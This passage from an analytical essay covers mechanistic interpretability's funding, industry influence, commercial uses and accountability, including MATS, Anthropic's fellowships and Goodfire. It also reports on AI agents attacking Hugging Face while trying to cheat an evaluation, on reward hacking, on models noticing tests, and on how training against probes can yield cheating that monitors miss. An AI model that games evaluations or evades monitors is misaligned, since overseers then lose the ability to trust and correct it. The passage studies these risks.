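METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

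The reason for the low risk matters as much as the conclusion that it is low. If the models are safe because they are weak, that safety will disappear as they improve, whereas good safeguards might last longer. Someone who read only that the risk was low could reasonably assume that Anthropic had its models under control.

This is stronger evidence of a misleading public picture than anything Casper had in 2024, because METR compared what the public could see with what Anthropic had withheld. But the review covered the company's case as a whole, so it can't show how much of the reassurance came from research on model internals. Anthropic also let an outside organisation see the withheld material and criticise it publicly, which suggests the company wasn't interested only in its image.

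Research on model internals can also cast doubt on reassuring results, as it did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed perfectly behaved in Anthropic's tests. Some of the field's best-known publicity has been alarming. Amodei told a wide audience in a 2025 essay that developers do not understand their own models, and Google DeepMind published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. A fair test of the first step would have to count announcements like these alongside the triumphant ones.

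### The two steps that nobody has measured

No published study appears to have tested the second and third steps of the argument, that claims about interpretability make people trust AI more and that they change lawmakers' views on regulation. The evidence for these steps consists of a viral post predicting that interpretability would be solved and models would be safe, some excited reactions to Cammarata, and a lobbyist's memo. The memo shows that somebody thought its argument was worth making to policymakers, but it isn't evidence that the argument persuaded them.

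The experiments on over-reliance that Bo and colleagues mention are suggestive at best. A person deciding whether to accept a model's answer is in a very different position from a legislator deciding whether to license the model's developer, and the legislator will probably hear from people on both sides.

The second step would not be difficult to measure, because researchers could reuse the design Hoes and Gilardi used to test the effect of headlines about existential risk. They could show some people an announcement about features in a language model, others the same announcement with its main limitation in the first line, and a control group nothing. They could then ask everyone how well developers understand their models and whether governments should regulate them. If putting the limitation first made little difference to the answers, careful wording would be a poor remedy, and critics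 would have a stronger case against the publicity itself.

The third step is harder, partly because the effect could be real but small. Suppose half of legislators hear the claim, a fifth of those believe it, and a fifth of the believers drop their support for a bill. Support would then fall by 2 percentage points. That might decide a close vote, but a survey could easily miss it. Support could also rise if some legislators concluded that companies can now inspect their models and have no excuse not to.

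Legislators are also hard to survey, and few would admit that a lobbyist had misled them. Written records may be more useful. A researcher could search hearings, committee reports and amendments for the claim that the black-box problem is solved, and check whether it came from Andreessen Horowitz's evidence and whether anyone corrected it at the time. If a committee gave the claim as a reason for weakening a bill, that would be the first good evidence for the third step.

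## Who pays for the research and trains its researchers?

A parliamentary committee checking whether anyone had solved the black-box problem would need experts with no stake in the answer. Some critics doubt that mechanistic interpretability has enough such experts. They suspect industry capture, which occurs when a field depends so heavily on companies that the companies' interests shape what its researchers ask, find or leave unsaid.

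Nobody can observe capture directly, but several signs would point to it:

- Companies decide which topics everyone else works on.
- Companies publish the results that suit them and hold back others.
- Researchers can't work without companies' models or computing power.
- Careers in the field lead into the companies.

These are signs of dependence. To prove that it has distorted the research, a critic has to show that a finding would have been different, or that a missing one would have appeared, if someone else had paid.

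### Where the money comes from

Frontier labs pay for much of the research by employing the people who do it, though they don't usually publish what they spend. In October 2026 Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new charitable fund. But Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that interpretability research will stay inside the company, because the research has for-profit value as well as public benefit.

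Outside the labs, the biggest donor to AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a way for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna to give away his Facebook fortune. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Coefficient Giving has conceded that it holds "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders.

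Another donor is Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Governments also pay for some of the work. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation gave $9 million to a project at Northeastern University that lets outside researchers experiment on the internals of large open models. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025, but its backers included Anthropic and Amazon.

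Even journalism about this money often depends on it. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

### Who sets the topics

The most careful survey of what the labs publish is *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024). They searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a large preprint archive, for papers from January 2022 to July 2024. Papers from the archive counted only if their first author worked at one of the three companies. They kept 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigned each to the best-fitting of 11 categories.

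Mechanistic interpretability had 19 papers, or 24%. Only research on learning from human feedback had more, with 31. No papers covered the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, and none covered controlling models that may be misaligned.

Delaney and colleagues thought interpretability would do little for a lab's image among customers but would impress the technical staff it wants to hire. They also suggested that interpretability's large share of the papers might reflect Anthropic's particular history and values more than commercial incentives in general. In support, they credit Anthropic with 12 of the 17 interpretability papers, though their own total is 19. The figure of 17 may be left over from an earlier version of the review, which missed some papers because of a coding error.

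No newer count of the labs' papers seems to exist. The closest is Silva and Oduro's survey of conferences, in which interpretability made up 35% of all safety papers from 2020 to 2025. The two counts define their subjects differently, but comparing them gives no reason to think that labs favour interpretability more than other researchers do. It also doesn't show whether the labs followed other researchers into interpretability or the reverse.

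Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that language researchers had been publishing on sparse representations since at least 2018, but the topic took off only after Anthropic reported promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023. They list 11 follow-up papers from the next year or so, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and others from independent researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that, in their experience, work from Anthropic often becomes a focus for the whole community.

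This is good evidence that one company can shift the field's direction, but it doesn't show that commercial interests caused the shift. Researchers tend to follow promising results wherever they come from. A company team also led the move away from the same method, when Google DeepMind published its disappointing results with it. Neel Nanda, who runs that team, told Wiblin in 2025 that the field had grown to a couple of hundred people. He considers it probably too popular compared with other alignment research, a view that would be surprising if the company were trying to keep academics working on circuits.

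Influence over topics may matter more for what gets left out. Delaney and colleagues expected three kinds of research to progress slowly without outside money, because labs had published little on them and had few incentives to do more. One was safety by design, which tries to build systems that are safe from the start, for instance with formal proofs. But their review can't test the sociotechnical critics' main complaint, because it covered only technical ways of developing safer models and deliberately left out research on the settings in which people use AI.

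### What stays unpublished

Sharkey and colleagues warn that companies, compared with universities, "publish selectively, often have financial conflicts of interest" and may disclose little. A company can mislead readers in this way without publishing anything false. Suppose that a share p of a lab's experiments succeed, and that it publishes a share a of its successes and a share b of its failures. The success rate that readers see is

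pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If half of a lab's experiments succeed and it publishes 90% of its successes but only 45% of its failures, readers will see a success rate of 67% instead of 50%, even if every paper is accurate.

Defenders of the labs often cite Google DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders, because the team had worked on the method and still published results against it. This shows that one company publishes at least some unfavorable results. It doesn't show that unfavorable results are as likely to be published as favorable ones, and outsiders can't measure either rate without a list of the experiments a lab has run. Medical researchers address a similar problem by registering trials before they begin, and interpretability teams could do the same for their larger projects.

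Interpretability may suffer less from this than other safety research. Delaney and colleagues regard it as relatively unproblematic to publish, whereas a paper on how attackers defeat a model's safeguards might help attackers. But a lab may still hold back an interpretability result that would help its competitors, or never get round to writing up a failure.

### Models and computing power

AI labs can run experiments on their own models that outsiders cannot. To suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, for example, Anthropic's researchers needed access to activations that the company does not share with the public. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in likewise depended on OpenAI for access, and they never got to question the main model.

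Much of the field's work doesn't require this kind of access. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from early 2026, Ryan Kidd says that outsiders keep producing excellent interpretability papers on models slightly behind the frontier. Kidd co-directs MATS, the largest training programme for AI safety researchers. He sees a stronger case for using the newest models in other areas, such as testing whether a weak model can supervise a strong one. Nanda told Wiblin that anyone outside a big lab could use a good open model to do research like his team's study of Gemini and the shutdown script.

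So these outsiders depend less on closed models than critics might assume, but most still depend on companies to make the open ones. Many of the experiments on bias used Google's Gemma models, and Kidd recommends Alibaba's Qwen. A company can't easily take back weights it has released, so it has little hold over researchers who use them. But it can decline to release its next model, and outsiders would then have to study increasingly outdated ones.

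Universities can afford the computing for some of this research. MATS gave each participant in its summer 2026 programme $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks, which is within reach of many university grants. Training sparse autoencoders for a very large model costs far more, so the labs' advantage is greatest in the kind of research Anthropic is known for.

### MATS

Many people who move into interpretability from outside machine learning come through MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London. By early 2026, MATS had trained 446 fellows over four years, with more than 100 mentors, including researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at non-profits such as METR and Redwood Research, and at the UK AI Security Institute. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and MATS made roughly 120 offers.

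The labs supply many of the teachers but hardly any of the money. These totals come from the donations listed in MATS's *Financial Transparency*:

| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation | $4.04 million | $20.01 million |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1.50 million | $0.45 million |
| Other cash donors | $0.71 million | $0.43 million |
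| AI companies (computing credits only) | $0.04 million | at least $0.10 million |

Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropy thus supplied about 65% of the cash in 2024 and 96% in 2025. If the donors lost interest, the programme would shrink drastically. Critics who talk only of industry capture can miss this dependence on donors. A researcher who wants to work on something that appeals to neither the labs nor Coefficient Giving has few other sources of support.

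MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni now work directly on AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded organisations in the area. No reliable published figure exists for the share who work at frontier labs. In a 2024 survey, three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities. Two of them were at Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model most of its abilities.

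In a 2025 survey that asked MATS alumni how the program had helped them, 32 mentioned research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The 123 respondents chose to take part, so they are probably more successful than average. Still, alumni who need a reference from a mentor at a lab have a reason to care what the lab thinks of their work, and this could affect which projects they propose even if they are honest.

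### Anthropic's fellowships

Anthropic runs its own training programme, which started as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, working in areas that include mechanistic interpretability. They don't need a doctorate or machine learning experience.

| | MATS (summer 2026) | Anthropic Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 4 months |
| Stipend | $15,000, plus housing and meals | $3,850 a week |
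| Computing budget | $12,000 in total | about $15,000 a month |
| Mentors | Labs, non-profits and government | Anthropic |
| Main funder | Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures | Anthropic |
| Reported outcome | About 80% of alumni work on AI safety or security | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic full-time |

At these rates, Anthropic spends roughly $127,000 on each fellow, not counting mentors' time. Its weekly stipend is about three times that of MATS, although MATS also covers living costs.

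The fellowship shows stronger signs of capture than MATS does. Mentors pitch ideas to the fellows, who choose from them and develop them together, and Anthropic says the projects should match its overall research priorities. Someone who thinks those priorities are wrong would probably apply elsewhere. More than a third of past fellows then took jobs at the company, though Anthropic says they joined to work on safety. It also says many others went on to do safety work at other organisations.

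But the programme also shares its work publicly. Over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship. Some of them released a free tool for tracing circuits, which outsiders can use on several open models to test their own hypotheses. Releasing such a tool suggests that the company isn't trying to make the field depend on it. Fellows also work mostly with open-source models and public interfaces, so other people have a good chance of checking their results.

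Staff also move from the programmes to the labs. Kidd lists managing Anthropic's external partnerships on AI safety among the jobs that former members of his team later took. He presents this as a sign of the programme's impact, and it is one, but a critic would see it as a sign of capture. The fact supports both readings, because a training programme that places people where they can affect AI will place many of them in the companies that build it.

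### The review that warned about corporate influence

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey and colleagues, who are themselves part of the field they describe, say that private companies' research teams strongly influence it and that those teams' results could serve corporate interests at the expense of safety. They also acknowledge that the companies' money and research have advanced the field considerably.

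Schmidt Sciences paid for the review and commented on it at various stages. Of the 29 people who wrote it, three list Anthropic as their employer, though one of them did the work before joining, and two list Google DeepMind. Two more work at start-ups. Company employees are therefore a minority. Sharkey was then at Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous behaviour, and has since moved to the start-up Goodfire.

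MATS has a larger presence in the list than the labs do. Nine of the 29 people list their affiliation as MATS or one of three organisations its alumni co-founded (Apollo Research, Timaeus and Leap Labs). Shared training and funding make the group look much more tightly knit, even though many of these people have never worked for a lab. Counting only company employees would make it look mostly independent.

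The review contains little sign that any of this softened it, and it includes passages that an employer hoping for good publicity would not have chosen. Sharkey and colleagues say the field has produced few tools that make leading AI systems safer in practice. They criticise researchers for leaving out simpler baselines, and they quote Andreessen Horowitz's false claim about the black box as an abuse of the field's work.

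In the review, Sharkey and colleagues say less about remedies. Their warning about corporate influence takes up part of one paragraph, and it comes with advice to communicate carefully. They do not suggest registering experiments, limiting what labs may fund or disclosing conflicts in more detail. The text alone doesn't show whether this reflects their interests or simply that they are experts on neural networks and not on research ethics.

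### FAccT's own dispute over industry money

Defenders of interpretability can reply that the field's critics have also taken companies' money. Google sponsored the FAccT conference, for example, until the conference suspended the sponsorship in 2021, after a dispute in which the company lost both leaders of its Ethical AI team. Timnit Gebru had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, and Google asked her to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. She refused to do either without further discussion and left in December 2020. She says Google fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, two months later.

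In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) compared computing with medicine and public health, where people have long worried about companies that pay for evaluations of their own products. They argued that FAccT needed to confront similar conflicts of interest.

This history shows that studying society doesn't protect a field from industry's influence. It doesn't refute the critics, because a conflict of interest in one field doesn't excuse one in another. Google's attempt to stop Gebru's paper is also stronger evidence of distortion than anything that has come to light in mechanistic interpretability, because the company objected to a particular piece of research and tried to keep its name off it. The paper still appeared at FAccT in 2021.

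Working for a company doesn't always prevent criticism either. Smart and Kasirzadeh were at Google Research when they argued that explanations centred on a model can miss the social causes of its outputs. Their argument may have been easier for Google to tolerate than Gebru's, since they questioned a method of explanation rather than the company's most important product.

### Dependence without proven distortion

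The best way to look for distortion would be to compare what company teams and outsiders find when they study the same thing. Sparse autoencoders allow a rough comparison. Anthropic, which had invested heavily in the method, presented it favourably in 2024. The teams at Google DeepMind and elsewhere that tested it against simpler methods in 2025 were much less impressed.

A critic would predict that pattern, but the teams' different questions could also explain it. Anthropic was asking whether the method would work at all on a large model, while the later teams were asking whether it beat the alternatives. Google DeepMind also reached much the same conclusion as the outsiders, despite its own investment in the method. On this evidence, a company's interests may influence which question it asks first, but there is no good evidence that they have changed the results.

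*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this kind of evidence doesn't address the problem. It compares safety organisations to an institute that evaluates drugs with a drug company's money. The arrangement is faulty even if the drugs work and the staff are honest, because it weakens the institute's ability to say that a drug doesn't work. By the same reasoning, an organisation that relies on money from Anthropic's staff becomes less able to call for limits on Anthropic, however well the company behaves now.

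The comparison is persuasive for organisations that judge the labs, such as auditors. It is weaker for a team that studies how a small open model completes sentences, because Anthropic has little interest in the result. Donors can also shape a field without changing anyone's mind, by funding people who already agree with them. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Transformer reports the accusation without establishing whether it is true, and a donor could have other reasons to turn down a campaign for a pause.

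This problem is about to grow. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies' stock market listings. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. That is nearly 30 times the total Coefficient Giving had given out by March.

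Most of the money may go to other causes, such as global health. But if only 1% went to AI safety groups, they would receive $1.1 billion, more than 50 times the cash MATS received in 2025. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, so recipients probably have a few months to decide what to accept.

Research groups have different policies on taking money from AI companies and their staff. METR, which judged Anthropic's risk report inadequate for ruling out misalignment, takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large labs. When Transformer checked, the Center for AI Safety and two other well-known non-profits had no published policy on donations from frontier lab employees. A group that adopts METR's rule will keep its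 independence, but it may have to compete for staff with groups that accept this money.

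## Do AI companies profit from the research?

A group that takes no money from AI companies can still help them profit if it publishes a technique that improves their models. Companies can also sell products and services built on interpretability, and the research may help their reputations. Anthropic openly expects some profit, since it gave the work's for-profit value as one reason for keeping it inside the company. This doesn't settle how the work would make money or whether anyone else would pay for it.

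### How knowledge of internals could improve a model

Sharkey and colleagues list better training and better inference among the field's goals. Inference, which means running a trained model, costs money every time somebody sends a prompt. A company could cut that cost by skipping the parts of a network that hardly affect the answer. The Qwen experiment by Cammarata's colleagues suggests there is a lot to skip. But they had to measure every neuron's activity before discarding the least active ones, and by then the computer had done much of the computation. To save money, engineers would need to predict, with little computation, which neurons will matter.

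Understanding a model's internals could also make training less wasteful. Developers often discover a fault introduced by training only when they test the model afterwards, and then they have to guess which examples caused it. In September 2026 Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes the data and code behind its models, described an alternative from Goodfire, the startup where Cammarata works. Goodfire studied the stage at which developers train a model on examples of better and worse answers. It predicted how the model's behaviour would change, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and tested fixes that kept the broader improvements.

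Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* says the company used one language model's internals to guide its training, and cut its hallucinations (false statements made with apparent confidence) by 58% without lowering its scores on standard benchmarks. Goodfire's method cost about 90 times less per intervention than having a second language model judge each answer. This saving is plausible because a model computes its activations anyway, and reading them takes little extra work.

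In none of these cases is a finding about internals known to have improved a model that a frontier lab sells. Ai2's models are open, and Goodfire doesn't name the model that hallucinated less. Anthropic's discovery about Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected a misleading test result, but no one has reported that it improved the product. The language model designs that Potts credits to interpretability come closer, but they are not products.

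The lack of a public example is weak evidence that the benefits don't exist, because a lab that found a cheaper way to train its models would have good reason to keep it secret. Delaney and colleagues also expect the economic benefits to be indirect, because nobody knows in advance which capabilities a better understanding will make possible. If so, even the lab might struggle to say how much money it had made from understanding a particular circuit.

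### The safety community's own objection

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk fear that if interpretability works, companies will use it mainly to build stronger models. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 forum essay, makes part of this argument when it says that success could be harmful, though it mostly argues that other methods would serve each safety goal better.

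If researchers achieved the field's most ambitious aim and translated GPT-4 into well-organised, annotated computer code, engineers could improve the program piece by piece, and an AI system might improve itself in the same way. The essay describes this outcome as too dangerous to be desirable. It raises a similar concern about handing interpretability research over to AI. Goodfire has since begun to sell this as a product, and its *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises an agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model.

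The essay also explains why a company might not use the same knowledge to restrain a model. Situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, could help it deceive its testers. But this awareness probably depends on ordinary information such as the date, the model's location and what its users need. A developer that removed all this information would have a less competitive product.

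Others in the safety community argue that AI companies have strong incentives to use any gain in capabilities and much weaker ones to submit to monitoring and control. On this view, researchers' intentions hardly matter, because companies will adopt the profitable uses of a published discovery first.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, shows how this can happen. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers first developed it for safety. It also made chatbots far more helpful, which gives companies their main reason to invest in it. It reduced offensive answers too, so the commercial benefit didn't cancel out the safety benefit. But anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could reasonably see the commercial benefit as a harm.

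The objection explains incentives better than it describes what interpretability has done so far. Its supporters can point to the monitor that OpenAI wasn't running when its agents attacked Hugging Face. They have much less evidence that discoveries about model internals have sped up the leading models. The break-ins also changed the incentives somewhat, since a lab that can't explain why its agents attacked another company has a commercial problem as well as a safety problem.

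### Goodfire's business

Goodfire has turned interpretability into a business more visibly than anyone else. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, used to lead a research team at Google DeepMind and contributed to Sharkey and colleagues' review. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes two lines of work: helping customers train, debug and monitor their models, and searching scientific models for knowledge that scientists don't yet have.

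Goodfire studied a biological model built by Prima Mente and identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. It also works with the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute. Its business is hard to place in the debate over safety and capabilities, because a hospital's interest in better dementia tests has little to do with either.

According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's custom research projects can easily cost more than a million dollars. The company also sells Silico, a platform that grew out of its internal tools, for $1,000 a month per user. Goodfire plans special pricing and grants for safety work, which fits its charter as a public benefit corporation.

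Less than a year after its founding, Goodfire raised $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures. Its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports that the company raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Eric Schmidt invested in that round, so he has a financial stake in a field that his philanthropy also supports, though this is not evidence that the stake influenced the grants.

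OpenAI was even more interested. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* connects its talks with Goodfire to the security breaches of summer 2026. Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff tried to work out how the company's AI had caused the breaches. They considered paying at least four times Goodfire's February valuation.

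Goodfire reportedly declined to be acquired because it thought it could be more valuable independently (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). On November 16, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would instead place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Their work could produce the missing example of a finding that improves a commercial model, although OpenAI describes the improvements it wants as safety improvements.

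The sums show that investors and at least one frontier lab expect interpretability to be worth a great deal. They are weaker evidence that it already is, because a buyer in a crisis may pay for scarce staff, for the chance of a breakthrough, or to keep both from a rival that already owns some of the company's shares.

### Selling assurance

An interpretability company could also sell assurance, meaning an outside judgement that a model is safe enough to use. Delaney and colleagues mention possible rules that would forbid developers to deploy a model without a guarantee, perhaps from interpretability, that it doesn't behave deceptively. Such rules would create a market for companies that can read a model's internals. When these companies or their investors recommend such certification, legislators should treat the recommendation partly as a sales pitch, even if it is also good policy.

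Nobody can currently sell a guarantee that a model has no hidden misalignment, because no method can rule it out. A certificate could record what an auditor looked for and did not find, which would be useful but much weaker than a guarantee.

Delaney and colleagues worry that outsiders paid by AI companies to design safety evaluations may make the tests too easy, because companies will prefer to hire people whose tests they can pass. They compare this with accountants who have been too lenient with the firms they audit.

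OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the startup Goodfire as one of four organisations that will independently evaluate the company's models and safeguards, alongside METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Yet one of OpenAI's main competitors has invested in Goodfire, and OpenAI itself has considered buying it. OpenAI's protocols cover the disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which should help, but disclosing these interests does not remove them.

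The terms differ between assessors too. Apollo Research will judge specific claims, such as whether training gave OpenAI's models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help but thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

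Contract work to find faults in a model can be worthwhile, but it would be misleading for OpenAI to later cite it as independent proof that the model was safe. The wider programme has already disappointed some researchers. Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

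### Useless and lucrative

Critics sometimes call interpretability useless and also accuse companies of profiting from it. Both can be true if "useless" means useless for safety, because a method that reduces errors on average can sell even if it doesn't prevent the rare failures that cause catastrophes. Suppose a model makes false statements in 100 of every 1,000 answers. Goodfire's 58% reduction would leave 42, and many customers would pay for that. But if a method stopped 58% of a model's attempts to sabotage its developer, 42 of every 100 would still get through, and one might be enough to cause a disaster.

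Hallucinations are also easier to work on than hidden aims, because engineers can check a false statement against the facts. Success with hallucinations is therefore a poor guide to success with hidden aims.

The two accusations may also concern different methods. A critic could be right that the field's most ambitious work has achieved little for safety, while a company makes money from simple probes, which are cheap to run. Investors can also profit from a rising valuation before anyone knows whether the tools work.

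Some versions of the two claims contradict each other, however. If studying internals has produced next to nothing, as Hendrycks and Hiscott say, it can't also have made models much more capable. The forum essay avoids this contradiction because its complaint about harm mostly concerns what interpretability might do if it succeeded.

Some commercially valuable work is also useful for safety. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without properly doing the task. The researchers built probes that detect reward hacking while the model runs. Customers don't want a coding agent that fakes its test results, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. A tool that catches this behaviour would improve the product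 and could have warned OpenAI of trouble.

### When a company's gain costs other people

Profit is a reason for suspicion only if somebody else pays for it. Let B be a project's benefit to the company, C its cost to the company, and E its effect on everyone else, which may be negative. The company will fund the project if

B > C,

but the project is good overall only if

B + E > C.

Fewer hallucinations presumably make E positive, since a patient who asks a chatbot about her medication is safer if it makes fewer mistakes. The company profits by giving her something she wants. Critics who object to this kind of benefit would have to object to nearly every improvement in AI, as Vertesi and colleagues come close to doing.

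E is more likely to be negative when the research makes models more powerful, because the company collects the revenue while outsiders bear much of the risk and get less time to prepare. Estimates of how negative E is depend on how dangerous people think the next models will be, and the same disagreement divides them over priorities.

A less obvious problem arises when a company uses its detectors for training. The forum essay quotes a warning that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." A model trained to avoid setting off a probe can either stop misbehaving or misbehave in ways the probe misses. Suppose a model cheats on 100 tasks and the probe detects 80 of those cheats. After training, the model might cheat on only 30 tasks, with the probe detecting five. Customers would have a much better product, but undetected cheats would rise from 20 to 25,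 and the probe would miss five in six cheats instead of one in five.

These numbers are invented, and training might remove the fault. A developer could check by keeping a few detectors out of training and using them only for tests. But the developer would lose some of the immediate benefit of those detectors, so competition could erode this safeguard.

### Safety work that pays less

The same inequality describes research that companies neglect even though it would help people, where B is smaller than C but B + E is larger than C. To find such research, Delaney and colleagues considered how each type of safety work might affect a company's products and its dealings with regulators.

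| Research | Would it make products more useful? | How might regulation affect the incentive? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Yes, substantially | It helps companies avoid prohibited outputs |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Possibly, but indirectly | It could help with compliance or bring on stricter rules |
| Multi-agent safety | Yes, as AI agents become common | Unclear responsibility makes rules hard to write |
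| Safety by design | Unlikely in the near future | Governments can't easily require speculative research |
| Model organisms | Not much | It could prompt new rules and create legal liability |

Model organisms are relatively simple models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the result. Companies have an incentive to avoid this work, because a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if it demonstrably knew how its products might be unsafe. Fear of liability could also discourage interpretability teams from looking for serious faults, or at least from writing down what they find.

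Regulation could give a company reason to pursue interpretability or to avoid it. Governments might want to require, for instance, that a driverless car ignore pedestrians' demographic details when it plans for a crash. A company that can read its model's internals could prove that it complies and might gain an advantage over competitors that can't. But if nobody could check compliance with such a rule, governments might never adopt it, so a company that dislikes regulation has some reason to leave its models opaque.

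On this analysis, interpretability is more profitable for companies than safety by design or model organisms, but less reliably profitable than learning from human feedback. This supports the critics' moderate charge that companies have commercial reasons to fund the research, and that donors who want to add something new might do more good elsewhere. It doesn't support the stronger claim that companies chose interpretability because it was the most profitable kind of safety work available.

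Delaney and colleagues reasoned about incentives rather than measuring them, and they deliberately left out the values of companies' leaders and staff. Events since 2024 have made some of their entries outdated. Hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which gives companies a stronger reason to study what happens when AI systems work together. Anthropic has trained flawed models to test its own auditing methods, despite the legal risk. One lab has considered paying over $5 billion for an interpretability company, so it probably now sees the benefits as direct.

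## Can people outside the companies use the research to hold them to account?

OpenAI can retrain its models in response to what Goodfire finds inside them. Few other people could do much with the same finding. If a regulator or a tenants' group learned that a particular circuit causes a particular error, it would have to understand the finding, check it, and then get the company to respond.

### Who needs to know what

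*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) objects to dividing the audience for explanations into experts and novices. It separates what people know from what they need. Knowledge can be formal, such as the mathematics of neural networks; instrumental, such as skill with software; or personal, learned from experience. It can concern machine learning, the subject of the decision, or the society around it. A woman applying for housing support may know nothing about neural networks but be more likely than an engineer to know that her payslip is out of date.

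People with very different knowledge can share an objective. Suresh and colleagues list seven objectives, from debugging a model to contesting a decision, and point out that lawyers, judges and activists may want to contest a decision, as may the person it affects. Showing that a particular output was unreliable is likely to help them do that, as is detecting mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour in the model. But explanations often don't reach these people. Suresh and colleagues cite earlier research in which many organisations said they wanted to give users insight into their systems, but only their own developers used the explanation methods.

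In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) match methods to the needs of developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and subjects, the people a decision affects. They match circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders with developers alone, and counterfactuals, which state what change would have altered the result, with the other three groups. They call these matches starting points and say elsewhere that auditors may need mechanistic insights too. But the reasons behind the matches are hard to dispute. Mechanistic methods require full access to the model, substantial computing power and a reader with technical training, and a benefits claimant usually has none of these.

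In Dhar and colleagues' main example, a hospital wants to explain a model that predicts which heart failure patients will be readmitted within 30 days. The researchers design the explanation for the clinician, who has to act on the prediction, but acknowledge that this choice risks leaving out the patient, whom the prediction is about.

### A refused application for housing support

Suppose an agency uses a language model to read applications for housing support and recommend decisions, and officials usually accept its recommendations. A woman who lost her job in March applies in May. Her file contains an old payslip for €1,900 a month, followed by a letter from her former employer confirming that the job ended. The model recommends refusal because it uses the €1,900 figure, which is above the €1,200 income limit. Researchers with full access to the model trace the mistake to a circuit that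 copies the first monthly figure in a file and ignores later corrections. This circuit is invented, but it resembles the attention heads that copy a name in GPT-2 small.

| | What they need | What the circuit would give them |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The income figure the agency used, and a quick way to correct it | Almost nothing |
| Her lawyer | Proof that the agency relied on a false fact, and signs that it did so with other people | A prediction of which other files the model misread |
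| Regulator | The number of people wrongly refused, who they were, and whether officials checked | A cause to look for wherever the same model is in use |
| Developer | The part of the model to change, and the side effects of changing it | Most of the first, and a start on the second |

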